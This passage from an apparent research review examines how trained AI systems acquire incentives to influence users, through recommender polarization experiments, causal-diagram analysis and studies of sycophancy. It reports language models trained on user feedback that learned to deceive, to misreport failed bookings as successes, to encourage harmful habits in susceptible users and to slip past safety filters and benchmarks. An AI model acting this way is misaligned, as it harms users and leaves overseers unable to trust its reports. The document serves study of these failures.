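Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) used this comparison in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* to define when a recommender exploits user tampering. It does so if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. Their experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows clearly how a trained system can come to act on an incentive.

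The recommender showed each simulated user 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Posts from the opposing side made left- and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts for another quarter, and mostly left-wing posts for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users. For the strong-left user, showing seven right-wing posts would lose about 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 clicks. If those posts raised her probability of clicking on left-wing posts to the maximum, fifteen left-wing posts would gain 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 clicks.

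The simulation gave the recommender no comparable way to influence a centrist user, and the recommender showed him what he already liked. This contrast tests the prediction, but imperfectly, because the centrist also started with different preferences. Training a second recommender in a simulation without polarization would have been a cleaner test. Still, it is hard to see why the recommender would show right-wing posts to left-wing users except for the posts' later effect on them.

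The researchers largely closed the first gap by choosing a basic form of Q-learning, which provably converges to the optimal policy. But the incentive doesn't seem to have been strong, since a simple policy that recommended ten posts at random and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Retraining nevertheless led to the polarizing strategy each time.

### Language models trained to please their users

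The most direct evidence on language models comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these examples, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

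The conversations fell into four groups, with 28 more specific scenarios and about 128,000 different openings.

| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a harmful habit | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking assistance | Not admitting that a booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
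| Action advice | The user taking a risky action and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the model could discover it only by randomly varying its replies. The original model had behaved well in most settings, but it already gave some bad advice about risky actions and often agreed with users about politics. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behavior, so the result isn't limited to one model.

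#### Picking out the susceptible users

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2 percent still rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to identify those users and give them harmful replies, while giving the others appropriate advice.

A model that couldn't tell users apart would rarely gain from this strategy. Suppose a harmful reply raises feedback by $g$ from a susceptible user and lowers it by $l$ from anyone else. If a fraction $p$ of users are susceptible, giving everyone harmful replies raises average feedback only when $pg > (1-p)l$. With $p = 0.02$, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. A model that can recognize susceptible users avoids the loss by giving harmful replies only to them, so any gain is enough.

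The model originally had notes describing susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up experiment, the only clue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the original notes. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with the others.

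These comparisons test whether behavior follows the incentive. The same model learned to treat two groups differently because the groups rewarded different replies. The color experiment makes it unlikely that the model was just repeating an association between gullible people and bad advice.

#### Which path did the model use?

In therapy-style conversations, the incentive can run directly from the reply to the rating, without passing through a change in the user. For example, a user who already wants to take drugs may approve of a reply that encourages him, even if it doesn't change what he believes or wants. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to users.

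Booking assistance is closer to the cases in earlier sections. The user can't see the error message, so a false claim makes her believe she has a booking, and she rates the assistant highly because of that belief. In action advice, the path runs through the user's decision and what happens to her afterwards. Both results agree with the diagram's prediction, but neither setting had a comparison group without the path. One could test the booking result by letting some users see the error message, and the advice result by making the risky action turn out badly for some users.

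The experiment also does not establish how much conversation length matters. Carroll, Foote and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, implies that influencing someone can become optimal over a long enough horizon. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to 10 turns but found no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence either way.

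The study used simulated users, which limits what it can show about real people. The booking tool always failed, for example, and the researchers deliberately made risky actions lead to better feedback. They wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who check their answers to factual and coding questions. That finding makes the general result more credible, though the stakes in that study were lower.

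#### Trying to train it away

Williams and colleagues mixed examples from existing safety datasets into the training data. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy conversations. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting.

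In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to make the user doubt whether she wanted to travel. The filter removed only the more obvious way of acting on the incentive and left the incentive in place. Similarly, the detector in REALab led an agent to tamper more gradually. The researchers had even told the filtering model that the user couldn't see the booking errors and that hiding them counted as deception.

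Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often showed little change after the harmful training. When only 2 percent of therapy users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behavior. A developer who relied on these tests could therefore wrongly conclude that a model had not followed the incentive.

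The model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. When Williams and colleagues asked it to reason before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. In one case, it wrote that it needed to validate a man's beliefs about methamphetamine to keep him coming back. But such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. Ward and colleagues' test for intent would instead check whether the model still gave the advice when good feedback was already guaranteed.

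### Incentives that come from the training procedure

The experiments so far gave the learner an objective that rewarded influence. Krueger and colleagues examined what happens when the stated objective doesn't. In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
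|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting now earns 0.5 more than cooperating. But an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the training algorithm to count only the current round's reward, so the agent should always defect. If it learns to cooperate, it is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances, which the objective does not reward.

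Ordinary short-sighted training almost always produced defection. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner's updates still used only the current reward, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Learners that had cooperated in the previous round tended to have higher scores when the algorithm selected which ones to copy.

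The other test was a prediction task in which the best predictions for two random quantities were both zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them added at least 0.25 to its expected squared error but made the other quantity exactly predictable at the next step. Learners trained in the ordinary way learned to predict zero. Population-based training often produced learners that predicted more than 0.5, which increased their immediate error but made the next task easier.

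These experiments test the assumption that training optimizes only the stated objective, and they do not contradict the path theorem. In a diagram that counts only the current reward, no path runs from a move through the next round to utility, so the theorem correctly implies that this utility gives no incentive to influence the next round. The path appears if the modeler also includes the step that determines which learners are copied.

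Some algorithms can cause the same failure without copying anything. In three of five runs, short-sighted Q-learning kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. Cooperation looked better than it was because the agent had mostly cooperated after earlier cooperation, when the reward was 0, and mostly defected after earlier defections, when the reward was −0.5. Uesato and colleagues' uncorrected Q-learning agents had a similar problem.

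One remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each cooperative move. This brought behavior in both tests close to that of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Whenever it displayed an article, users became more interested in that topic, and those who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training only above 60 percent accuracy, perhaps because weaker recommenders couldn't exploit their influence on users. Context swapping did not work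 well in this simulation.

This matters for methods such as MONA, which rely on short-sighted training. If a developer trained several MONA agents and kept the one with the best long-term results, that choice could bring back an incentive the training had removed.

### Models that people use

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they might have increased sycophancy. It also said that the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that the company had focused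 too much on short-term feedback.

This episode fits what a diagram would predict for a model trained on users' approval, but it doesn't test the prediction, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI also tries out candidate models on small groups of users and compares the models' ratings and usage. In principle, choosing between models this way could favor one that influences its users, even if nothing in its training rewarded that.

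Sycophancy in a released model is also poor evidence that the model learned from people's approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in the open models SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. After pretraining on large amounts of text, the models learned from example answers, and then from comparisons between better and worse answers. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check. The table averages the published scores across the three models.

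| Type of sycophancy | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Affirming the user when giving personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after the example-answer stage was in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, and most of it came after preference training, when the score rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than human preferences.

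This counts against the common view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, but it doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues' results. The preference methods used on these three models learn from comparisons recorded in advance, so no rater reacts to the model as it changes. Williams and colleagues repeatedly collected new feedback on the updated model, which let training reinforce whatever behavior had just earned good feedback.

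Other evidence on where sycophancy comes from is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early study found sycophancy in pretrained models, but the finding did not replicate on OpenAI's models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that sycophancy often increases after preference training, and explains how flaws in human feedback could lead a model to put agreement before accuracy.

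Sycophancy can also be a side effect of a different goal. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth increased wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by about 11 points when the user had stated a belief. This can happen even if a diagram of the warmth objective has no path through the user's approval.

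Current models can change what people believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. This result doesn't establish that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to use that ability.

In some experiments, researchers give a model a manipulative goal instead of letting it learn one from users' reactions. In one such experiment, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. When the interface pointed out the model's tactics and hidden incentives, people's beliefs moved 78 percent less toward that objective. This suggests that people's awareness can weaken a causal path through their beliefs.

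Developers have begun to measure models' tendency to manipulate people separately from their ability to do so. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, measures both how effectively a model manipulates people and how often it uses manipulative techniques. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The measure of tendency bears more directly on what a trained system does. But to find out whether feedback caused that tendency, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without feedback.

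## What is lost when the diagram misrepresents the person?

Suppose a designer proves that a recommender has no incentive to change its readers' opinions, and training produces a recommender that follows its incentives exactly. Readers may still end up polarized if the diagram misrepresents them. The value of the proof then depends on the kind of mistake in the diagram.

The path criterion holds for every choice of functions and probabilities that fits the diagram, so mistakes about numbers don't affect it. If polarized readers click at a rate of 0.95 instead of 0.70, a proof that no path runs through their opinion is still valid. But mistakes about arrows can matter a great deal, particularly when an arrow is missing. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) locates a causal diagram's assumptions in its missing arrows.

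An unnecessary arrow makes a conclusion weaker, but not false. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) gives an example from a different problem, estimating the size of an effect. With the correct graph, the reported values ran from 0.01 to 0.41. Adding one wrong arrow widened the range to −0.23 to 0.59, and adding two widened it to −0.35 to 0.67, but both ranges still contained the correct one. A designer could therefore avoid false proofs by drawing every conceivable arrow. But then everything a person thinks or feels after seeing a post would lie on a path to utility, and the criterion could not rule out an incentive to influence any of it.

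### A mood hidden inside an arrow

The running example has an arrow from posts to clicks. Suppose inflammatory posts also agitate the reader, her agitation makes her click more, and the diagram has no node for her mood. The arrow from posts to clicks then includes the effect that posts have on clicks through her mood.

| Posts | Opinion | Mood | Probability of a click (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
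| Calm | Moderate | Settled | 0.50 |
| Inflammatory | Moderate | Settled | 0.40 |
| Inflammatory | Moderate | Agitated | 0.60 |
| Inflammatory | Polarized | Agitated | 0.70 |

The click logs look the same as before, with 0.50 for calm posts and 0.70 for inflammatory ones. The earlier figure of 0.40 might have come from a laboratory test in which volunteers saw each post too briefly to become agitated. On the platform, inflammatory posts agitate everyone.

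The designers now protect the reader's opinion with a path-specific objective, which scores posts as if the reader will stay moderate. If they calculate it correctly, inflammatory posts score 0.60 and calm posts 0.50. The recommender therefore shows inflammatory posts, which polarize every reader as a side effect.

The proof about opinion still holds, because the objective has no path through opinion. But the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on mood. If the reader's mood were what it would have been after calm posts, the score would fall from 0.60 to 0.40. The designers could not have found this incentive with their diagram, because the criterion applies only to variables with nodes.

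Armstrong and Gorman compare this problem to a partial derivative, which has a definite meaning only if we know which other variables stay constant. If the designers hold both opinion and mood at their original values, inflammatory posts score 0.40 and the recommender chooses calm ones. But the designers must first think to include mood, and they may overlook other states, such as boredom or loneliness.

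Leaving out a node does not invalidate the proof if the modeler keeps an arrow for every route that ran through it. In the mood example, the arrow from posts to clicks does this. But suppose polarized readers click more only because polarization makes them restless. A modeler who leaves out restlessness has to draw an arrow from opinion straight to clicks. Without that arrow, the path through opinion disappears from the diagram, and the designer can "prove" that an existing incentive is absent.

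A hidden cause may also lie outside the recommender's control. For example, a reader's job might influence both her opinions and how often she clicks. This violates the assumption that the exogenous variables are independent, but the proof that a missing path rules out an incentive still holds when they are correlated, because it compares utilities separately for each setting of those variables.

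Estimates of what readers would do are less robust. If posts affect mood, and mood affects both opinion and clicks, then mood is the $W$ in Avin and colleagues' condition. Even unlimited experiments on posts, opinions and clicks may then not determine the score that protects opinion. Designers whose diagram omits mood would wrongly conclude that they could calculate that score.

### Nodes that combine different things

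Suppose a reader used to object to a proposed tax and now accepts it. She may have learned something from the arguments she read, or she may have seen the same slogan so often that she stopped objecting. A diagram that represents her opinion as a single node doesn't distinguish between the two.

If a diagram combines what a person learns and how weary she is into one node, and that node keeps all the arrows of its parts, the analysis won't wrongly rule out an incentive to influence either part. If no path runs through the combined node, none runs through either part. But the analysis can suggest an incentive that doesn't exist. Suppose posts affect only what she learns, and only her weariness affects clicks. Neither part lies on a path from posts to clicks, but the combined node does. Protecting the combined node also has a drawback, because the system no longer gets credit for teaching her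 anything.

Here an experiment can miss an incentive that the graph shows. Suppose a series of posts has a click rate of 0.50. The posts satisfy the reader's curiosity, which lowers the rate by 0.10, and wear her down, which raises it by 0.10. An experimenter who undoes both effects together, as a single change in opinion, still finds a rate of 0.50 and concludes that there is no incentive. Undoing only the wearing down would lower the rate to 0.40, which shows that wearing her down does gain clicks.

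Splitting a person into more nodes creates its own problems. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) advises modelers to choose logically independent variables, so that no value of one variable excludes a value of another. Suppose one node represents whether a reader is polarized and another how much she dislikes the other side. If being polarized partly means disliking the other side, a modeler cannot hold the first node at "polarized" while setting the second to "not at all." A nested counterfactual that requires this combination is meaningless.

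### Arrows that the modeler left out

Giving feedback can change what a person thinks. Suppose a news site asks readers whether they agree with a post. The system chooses between a neutral question and a leading one, and it gets a reward of 1 for each reader who returns the next day. The designers draw one arrow from the question to the answer and another from the reader's opinion to whether they return. They assume that answering doesn't change anyone's opinion, so their diagram has no path from the question through opinion to the reward.

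Now suppose that readers who say they agree come to hold the view more firmly, which raises their chance of returning by 10 percentage points. If 60 percent agree with the leading question and 30 percent with the neutral one, the leading question brings back, on average, three more readers for every 100 asked. The diagram is missing an arrow from answer to opinion. Adding it completes the path through opinion, and the proof fails. The feedback also violates the privacy assumption described earlier.

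When the missing influence is weak, so is the incentive. If changing a variable never changes expected utility by more than $\eta$, then the two sides of the definition of an instrumental control incentive differ by at most $\eta$. But a weak incentive can still determine what a system does. The two questions are equally good in the designers' diagram, so the 0.03 determines which one the system asks. Across ten million readers, it amounts to 300,000 return visits.

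Modelers can also draw an arrow backwards. Suppose polarized readers click more often than moderate ones. Polarization may make people click, or people may become polarized by reading the articles they click on. If the click comes first, opinion does not lie on a path to a reward that counts that click. Both diagrams have an arrow between every pair of the three variables, so both can fit any click log equally well. To find out which is right, a researcher would have to change opinions before readers click, or at least measure which changes first.

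Leaving out a variable can lead a modeler to draw an arrow that doesn't exist. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) studies how someone can mislead an audience by choosing which variables to reveal. It shows that the audience's causal model can fit the data and still contain a link that the true model lacks. For example, if a reader's job influences both her opinion and her clicks, a modeler who doesn't know about the job may mistakenly draw an arrow from opinion to clicks. In incentive analysis this mistake only causes a false alarm, whereas the reversed arrow gives false reassurance.

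The correct arrows may also change over time, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge is hard to represent in a causal diagram. A reader who cancels her newspaper may come to depend on the recommender for news she used to check elsewhere. A diagram that was accurate when she joined might omit an influence that matters a year later.

### User models that engineers keep retraining

A modeler can draw every arrow between the variables correctly and still miss an influence on the rules that connect them. For example, the redesigned recommender earns reward for the clicks a user would make with her original opinions. Engineers start with a correct estimate of 0.40 for moderate readers who see inflammatory posts, so the recommender shows calm posts, apart from a few inflammatory ones that it picks at random.

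Suppose each new reader arrives moderate and sees one post. Once a month, the engineers replace each prediction with the average of the old prediction and the latest click rate. The few readers who see inflammatory posts become polarized before they decide whether to click, and they click at a rate of 0.70. The prediction for inflammatory posts rises from 0.40 to (0.40 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.55. That exceeds the 0.50 for calm posts, so the recommender switches to inflammatory posts for nearly everyone. Another month of the same data raises the prediction to 0.625, and it keeps rising toward 0.70.

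The diagram of a single choice doesn't show this change in the predictions. Kenton and colleagues show it by giving each variable a second node, called its mechanism, which represents the rule that determines the variable. If engineers fit the predictions to past users, an arrow runs from the rule by which posts change opinions to the rule for predicted clicks, and another runs from the rule for predicted clicks to the recommender's policy. So the recommender adapts to how its posts influence people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence.

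They accept that Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a different way of producing the predictions, but the ordinary diagram looks the same for both systems. They conclude that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only when no mechanism except the agent's policy depends on other mechanisms. This requirement is in addition to getting the ordinary arrows right.

### Misreading what feedback means

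A system that learns what someone wants from her feedback needs a model of how that feedback depends on her preferences. Suppose an assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that its user likes its plan for her week. It assumes that she gives a thumbs-up with probability 0.8 if she likes the plan and 0.2 if she doesn't, whether or not the assistant flatters her. The probability it assigns to her liking the plan therefore rises to 0.8 after a thumbs-up and falls to 0.2 after a thumbs-down.

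According to the assistant's own model, the average of its later beliefs is 50 percent whether or not it flatters the user, so the learning looks uninfluenceable. But suppose flattered users give a thumbs-up 95 percent of the time, whatever they think of the plan. After flattery, the assistant's average belief is then 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 77 percent, so flattery biases what the assistant learns even though it doesn't plan to mislead itself.

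Leaving out the arrow from flattery to the rating did more damage than an error in the numbers alone would have. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 for a user who likes the plan and 0.4 for one who doesn't, with or without flattery. The assistant is then overconfident after every rating, but its average belief is 50 percent whatever it does, so flattering the user cannot bias what it learns. Other guarantees do depend on how variables combine, as decoupled approval's does when influence raises some scores more than others.

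Feedback can also be misleading when the system has no influence on the person. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates users whose preference depends only on the quality of a response. A hidden variable, user engagement, affects both the quality and length of responses. The reward model has only a noisy measure of quality, so it uses length as further evidence of quality, with a weight of about 0.53. Padding a response then raises its reward without making it better.

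In the same simulation, a corrected reward model gives length a weight of about zero, which is right because length has no effect on preference there. With real users, designers would first have to establish that nobody simply likes longer answers.

### People who respond to the system's policy

A person may react to what she expects a system to do, as well as to what it has done. Suppose readers pay for a month of a news service before they see that month's posts, and the recommender's reward is the subscription revenue. In a diagram of one month's choice, no path runs from posts to revenue, because readers have already paid. The criterion therefore rules out an incentive to influence what readers think.

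But readers know the service's reputation, and more of them may subscribe if its policy is to show inflammatory posts. The policy then affects revenue through readers' expectations, although no single post does. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar two-agent game, in which each agent's decision affects only the other agent's utility. They leave open which agents would learn to exploit this kind of influence. A company that compares policies by revenue and keeps the most profitable one could exploit it without any of its recommenders planning to.

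Carey notes that treating people as strategic can also remove incentives. The single-agent criterion allows any reaction consistent with the diagram's arrows, including foolish ones. If readers have their own goals and recognize bait, many of those reactions will never occur, so an analysis with several agents might rule out an incentive that the single-agent analysis allows.

People can exploit a system's model of them too. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) studies users who imitate someone with different preferences to change the incentives that a personalized system offers them. One such user already prefers the sustainable option. Suppose it is worth 3 to her, while the alternative is worth 2. The system offers a bonus of 2 for the sustainable option, on 80 percent of days to people who seem reluctant and on 10 percent of days to people who seem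 willing. (These numbers are invented.)

If she always chooses the sustainable option, she averages 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.2 a day. If she chooses it only when she gets a bonus, the system classifies her as a reluctant user and offers bonuses more often, so she averages 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. A diagram in which her choices depend only on her preferences and today's offer would misrepresent her by leaving out this incentive to hold out for bonuses.

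The paper assumes that a user who manipulates the system keeps imitating one profile, because planning a more elaborate strategy would be too difficult. Other assumptions are possible. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, observes that people adapt strategically to decision rules but seldom know the rules in full, and that no single model of their partial knowledge has become standard. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives a complete account of the interventions possible in a multi-agent diagram, but calculating their effects takes a lot of computation. A designer who replaces the passive reader with a strategic one has to decide what that reader knows and how far ahead she thinks.

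### Finding the arrows by experiment

Kenton and colleagues propose discovering the diagram by intervening. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, an experimenter holds all the other variables fixed, changes the first, and checks whether the second changes. The experimenter tests mechanisms the same way, by changing the rule that determines a variable, letting the system adapt, and checking whether its policy changes.

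In one example, a mouse on slippery ice can go left or right to look for cheese. It learns to go to the side where the cheese usually lies, and if the experimenter moves the cheese to the other side, it learns to go there instead. The mouse also adapts to how the ice makes it slip, but it would stop adapting if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. Its position is therefore only a means of getting the cheese. Under this approach, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

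Applied to recommenders, the method can distinguish systems that share a diagram. Suppose engineers train each recommender in two simulations that are identical except that inflammatory posts polarize readers in only one of them. With the click rates of the original running example, the results would be:

| What the recommender maximizes | Posts shown if inflammatory posts polarize | Posts shown if they don't |
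|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | Inflammatory | Calm |
| Predicted clicks, from a model that engineers retrain on new users | Inflammatory | Calm |
| Predicted clicks, from a fixed and accurate model of moderate readers | Calm | Calm |

Only the last recommender ignores how its posts affect opinions. The experimenter has to retrain each system, because a system with frozen parameters can't adapt. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as part of the agent and say that the trained policy alone usually isn't an agent.

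Their theorem guarantees the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that agents behave optimally after every intervention. Another is that experimenters can make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like. Experimenters can do this in software, but they can't make a real reader's opinions respond to posts according to an arbitrary rule.

The method can also fail when a person and a machine have the same goal. Kenton and colleagues consider an assistance game, in which a robot helps a human and both have the same utility. This violates another of the theorem's assumptions, and their procedure assigns the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent. An analyst studying whether the robot manipulates the human would then have a diagram that doesn't distinguish between them.

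The procedure also cannot find a variable that is missing from the experimenter's list. In the mood example, it would correctly report an arrow from posts to clicks but would not show that mood mediates the effect. Omissions can even change what counts as a goal, because if the modeler leaves out a utility variable, the procedure labels that variable's causes as utilities instead.

Carey considers whether designers could get the causal model from the agent itself. A theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. But Carey points out that real systems fail under some changes, and that whatever they have learned is spread across many parameters and hard to interpret. The theorem also covers only the effects of interventions, so the agent might be unable to answer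 questions about nested counterfactuals.

### How wrong would an assumption have to be?

If designers can't test an assumption, they can at least work out how large an error would change their conclusion. Researchers who study causal mediation call this sensitivity analysis. In the mood example, a hidden effect of more than 0.10 changes which posts the protected objective favors, and agitation added 0.20.

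The same approach applies when only some readers stay moderate after seeing inflammatory posts. Suppose the readers who stay moderate click at a rate of 0.40. Nobody knows how often the others would have clicked if they had stayed moderate, so that rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Readers who stay moderate | Possible click rate if everyone stayed moderate | Rate the others would need for inflammatory posts to beat calm ones |
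|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 to 0.94 | Above 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.20 to 0.70 | Above 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.36 to 0.46 | Impossible |

If 90 percent of readers stay moderate, calm posts win whatever the rest would have done. If only 10 percent do, the designers have to argue that the other readers are not much more inclined to click. The analysis is therefore least conclusive where posts change the most people. It also covers only the errors someone thought to include, so the designers would not have learned about mood from it unless they had allowed for some hidden effect of that kind.

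### Designs that assume less about people

Some designs, including *MONA*, don't require predicting how an uninfluenced person would behave. Armstrong and Gorman mention an older one, proposed by Armstrong, in which the agent acts as if a random future event will have a particular outcome. For example, a forecasting system could plan as if a later coin toss will keep its forecast secret. It would then gain nothing from people's reactions to the forecast, and its designers would not need to model those reactions. Since the coin toss is independent of everything the system does, the problem of the mace and the player's skills doesn't arise. But the method would make a tutor useless, because a tutor has to plan for the student to hear the lesson.

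Penalties for changing people can also work with less knowledge. Carey suggests measuring a recommender's impact by comparing the distribution of opinions it produces with the distribution under a baseline policy. A randomized trial can measure both, and nobody has to know what a particular reader would have thought otherwise. But changes to individuals can cancel out. If the recommender turned every left-wing reader right-wing and an equal number of right-wing readers left-wing, the two distributions would be identical and the penalty would be zero.

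### The part that designers control

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that incentive analysis requires knowing the causal structure, but they argue that the arrows often follow directly from how designers build the agent and its objective. This is a good answer for the part of the diagram that describes the machine, because engineers decide which data the recommender receives and how the code calculates its reward. An auditor can check whether the code ever reads a survey of users' opinions. If it doesn't, no arrow runs directly from the survey to the reward.

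Designers have to discover the arrows on the human side of the diagram. Nobody designed the influence of mood on clicking, and an auditor cannot find it by reading code. Designers still have some protection, because every path has to end at the reward and they control what goes into it. If nothing in the reward can depend on the person after the system has influenced her, the proof holds no matter how badly they understand her.

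Most useful systems don't meet that condition, because their rewards depend on what people do. A click is a single number in the code, but it reflects the reader's mood, her opinions, and everything else that led her to click. The redesigned recommender uses predicted clicks to remove the arrow from the code, but retraining can bring the influence back.

Carey's work on shutting systems down shows the same division. He proves that an AI system will not harm its human overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. Designers can try to make the system obedient and cautious, but Carey writes that a theory of the overseer's vigilance is still needed, in particular of how to give a system an incentive to tell her everything she needs to know.
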